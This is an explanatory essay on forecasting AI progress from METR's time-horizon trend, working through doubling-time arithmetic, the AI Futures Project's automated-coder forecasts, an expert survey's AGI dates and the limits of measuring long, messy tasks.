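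If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the time to reach a target horizon is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target/current). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a current 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added that model to its chart on 8 May 2026, so the dates in the table count from May 2026.

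| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | 5 months (October 2026) | 10 months (March 2027) |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's horizon at four hours. Starting from four hours would make every date in the four-month column only six weeks earlier. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the eight-hour horizon by four months and the one-year horizon by more than two years.

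This also limits what a forecaster can learn from one new model. A horizon twice as long as expected might mean that progress has sped up, or it might come from a single good release while the trend stays the same. In the second case, every later date moves earlier by only one doubling time.

### A date for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has used METR's trend to estimate when AI companies will have an "automated coder". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say a company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast depends on the time horizon an automated coder would need, how quickly horizons double, and some allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and an engineer's job.

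Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, had required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Eli Lifland's new estimate was 4.5 months.

From a starting point of 3 hours 6 minutes, the old settings require 10.9 doublings over 60 months, and the new ones require 9.3 doublings over 37 months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months at the new rate. The shorter doubling time saves the other 16 months or so.

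A forecaster can lengthen the required horizon to allow for real work being harder than METR's tasks. Few programming tasks take one person a whole year, so if METR's tasks were a fair sample of an engineer's job, a horizon much shorter than that would probably be enough. Someone who thinks real work is ten times harder than its length suggests can multiply the required horizon by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. Another forecaster might add a fixed delay for skills that the tests leave out, but METR's chart doesn't show how large the multiplier or the delay should be.

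Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date is about a year earlier than the June 2029 in the table. One way to get an earlier date is to assume that the doublings speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months, which gives June 2028. On that assumption the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so small disagreements about the speed-up change the forecast a lot.

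Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this is a huge weakness of the method. People disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises. They also aren't sure what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, and extend that trend until uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide. With invented numbers, going from an uplift of 3 to an uplift of 33 takes four doublings, because uplift minus one grows from 2 to 32. This method is closer to the event they care about, but it relies heavily on engineers' judgements of their own productivity.

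AI Futures Project has also compared events with the dates in its *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026 it estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July its estimate of the pace was closer to 75%.

### A new estimate in November 2026

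According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

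The forecasters then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. A company with such a system would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

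This is a large change to base mainly on one company and one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't examine it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

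The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks people who followed the companies' own statements should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He also warns that in an exponential forecast, a small change in acceleration can produce a very different date.

### The expert panel's two answers

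The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when a model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median AI expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

It also asked whether and when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A qualifying system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

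The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Together these make only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. Combining medians from separate answers is only approximate, but headlines that give 2050 as the experts' even-odds date are wrong by several years.

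The answers about software look odd together. The 80% record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts didn't expect that until 2030. These answers imply that the doubling time will rise from seven months to nearly three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, but it seems more likely that many gave a round date without extrapolating the trend.

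Mythos Preview nearly reached their end-of-year figure before the survey closed. Models may also have passed the eight-hour mark by the autumn. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's models have a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% success, though he got this by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not by measuring it directly.

### What could fill twenty years

Forecasts can consistently place AGI 20 years after AI can do eight-hour software tasks, because AGI requires more than the ability to do those tasks. The table starts from the experts' date of 2030 and adds three assumptions with illustrative values.

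| Further assumption | Extra doublings | Extra time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a horizon of a working year | 8.0 | 4.6 years |
| The slowest occupation has a horizon 100 times shorter than software | 6.6 | 3.9 years |
| Employers need 99% success instead of 80% | 4.6 | 2.7 years |
| Total | 19.2 | 11.2 years |

The last assumption uses the curve above with β equal to 1. Together, these assumptions give a date of about 2041. For the date to be 2050, the average doubling would have to take about a year. That could happen if spending on computers grows more slowly, or if later doublings need kinds of training data that don't exist yet.

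A hundredfold lag is plausible. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that takes AI the longest.

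The cost limit and waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could both add time. Some experts may think that completing software tasks of any length would not show the abilities that other jobs need, in which case adding doublings is the wrong calculation.

The experts may also have had no explanation for the gap in mind, because they never connected the two answers. Their date for AGI might reflect a general impression of progress, as the 13-year shift in AI researchers' date for HLMI seems to. Asking each panellist for a date for AGI on the assumption that AI becomes able to do eight-hour tasks in 2027 would help to test this.

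### Measuring long tasks

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it was using in May 2026. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and the best models had begun to solve some of the longest in the set. The set also has fewer long tasks, and the human times for them are more often estimates.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been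 a statistical artefact.

Even so, the noisy figure was useful to Cotra. In January she had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, slightly above the long-run trend, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, a model with a horizon of roughly 12 hours made her forecast look much too low.

On 20 November, METR released an updated chart with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it is at Cotra's 80th percentile. The doubling time is close to the four months that Kokotajlo chose in April, so the trend in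 public models hadn't obviously sped up or slowed down.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects to the human times, calling METR's sample of testers small and biased. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the testers come to each task without context. If every time were too long by the same factor, the starting point would be wrong but the doubling time would still be right. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious because it would distort the trend itself.

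### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark them. Witkin lists other differences from many real jobs that METR had pointed out: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

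Naam tries to measure the difference with the companies' own data. He finds that AI could do real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The benchmark trend implied horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

If the ratio stayed fixed at 33, it would only delay the dates by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the more serious claim that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

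OpenAI's own figures seem more encouraging. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two accounts can both be right, because agents may be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because success rose much more on long tasks than on shorter ones. The 80% figures are rough because they lie well outside the range of these data, though the October figure agrees with Naam's.

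A forecaster has to choose a success rate that fits the event being forecast. An agent that succeeds half the time can save an engineer time if its failures are easy to spot, but a company that wants to dismiss its engineers needs something much more dependable.

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results alone can't show how quickly judgement is improving, but repeating the tasks with later models could. If success on them stays near zero while the software horizon keeps doubling, Naam's case will be much stronger.

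### The same scores and different dates

Even with better measurement, Lifland and Ege Erdil could agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about when general AI will arrive, like the early and late groups in the 2025 survey. Lifland treats longer software horizons as steps towards automating AI research, which would then speed up everything else. Someone with Erdil's view can accept the scores without accepting that longer horizons will lead to this speedup.

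In the arithmetic above, forecasters differ about the required horizon and the allowance for real work. If a forecaster thinks a horizon of one working year is enough, the May 2026 record has to double 9.3 times. A forecaster who thinks that most jobs depend on abilities the tasks don't test has no number to put into the calculation, and she would learn very little from a new record on METR's chart. She might learn more from seeing companies stop hiring people for a whole occupation.

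In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's first results did not imply AGI within five years and were useful mainly as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

A horizon can be informative in that way even to someone who accepts the trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. The doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but without the jump required for the fastest scenarios.

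The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that different definitions of AGI explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The report also says the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and it recommends support for forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

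Milestones 6 to 24 months away would suit such a tournament. With a doubling every four months, that allows for one and a half to six doublings, enough to distinguish a real change in the trend from one lucky release. The results would also arrive early enough to affect decisions. RAND's report suggests two events that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either could become a tournament question once someone defines what counts as a project and how to measure the share of research that is automated.

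To help with the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, the tournament would need questions that they would answer differently. It could ask whether a company will run a product for six months without human engineers, or whether METR's staff will use a test that a model designed. They would probably give similar answers to a question about another software benchmark. Each entrant could also state in advance how much a Yes and a No would each change their predicted date for general AI.
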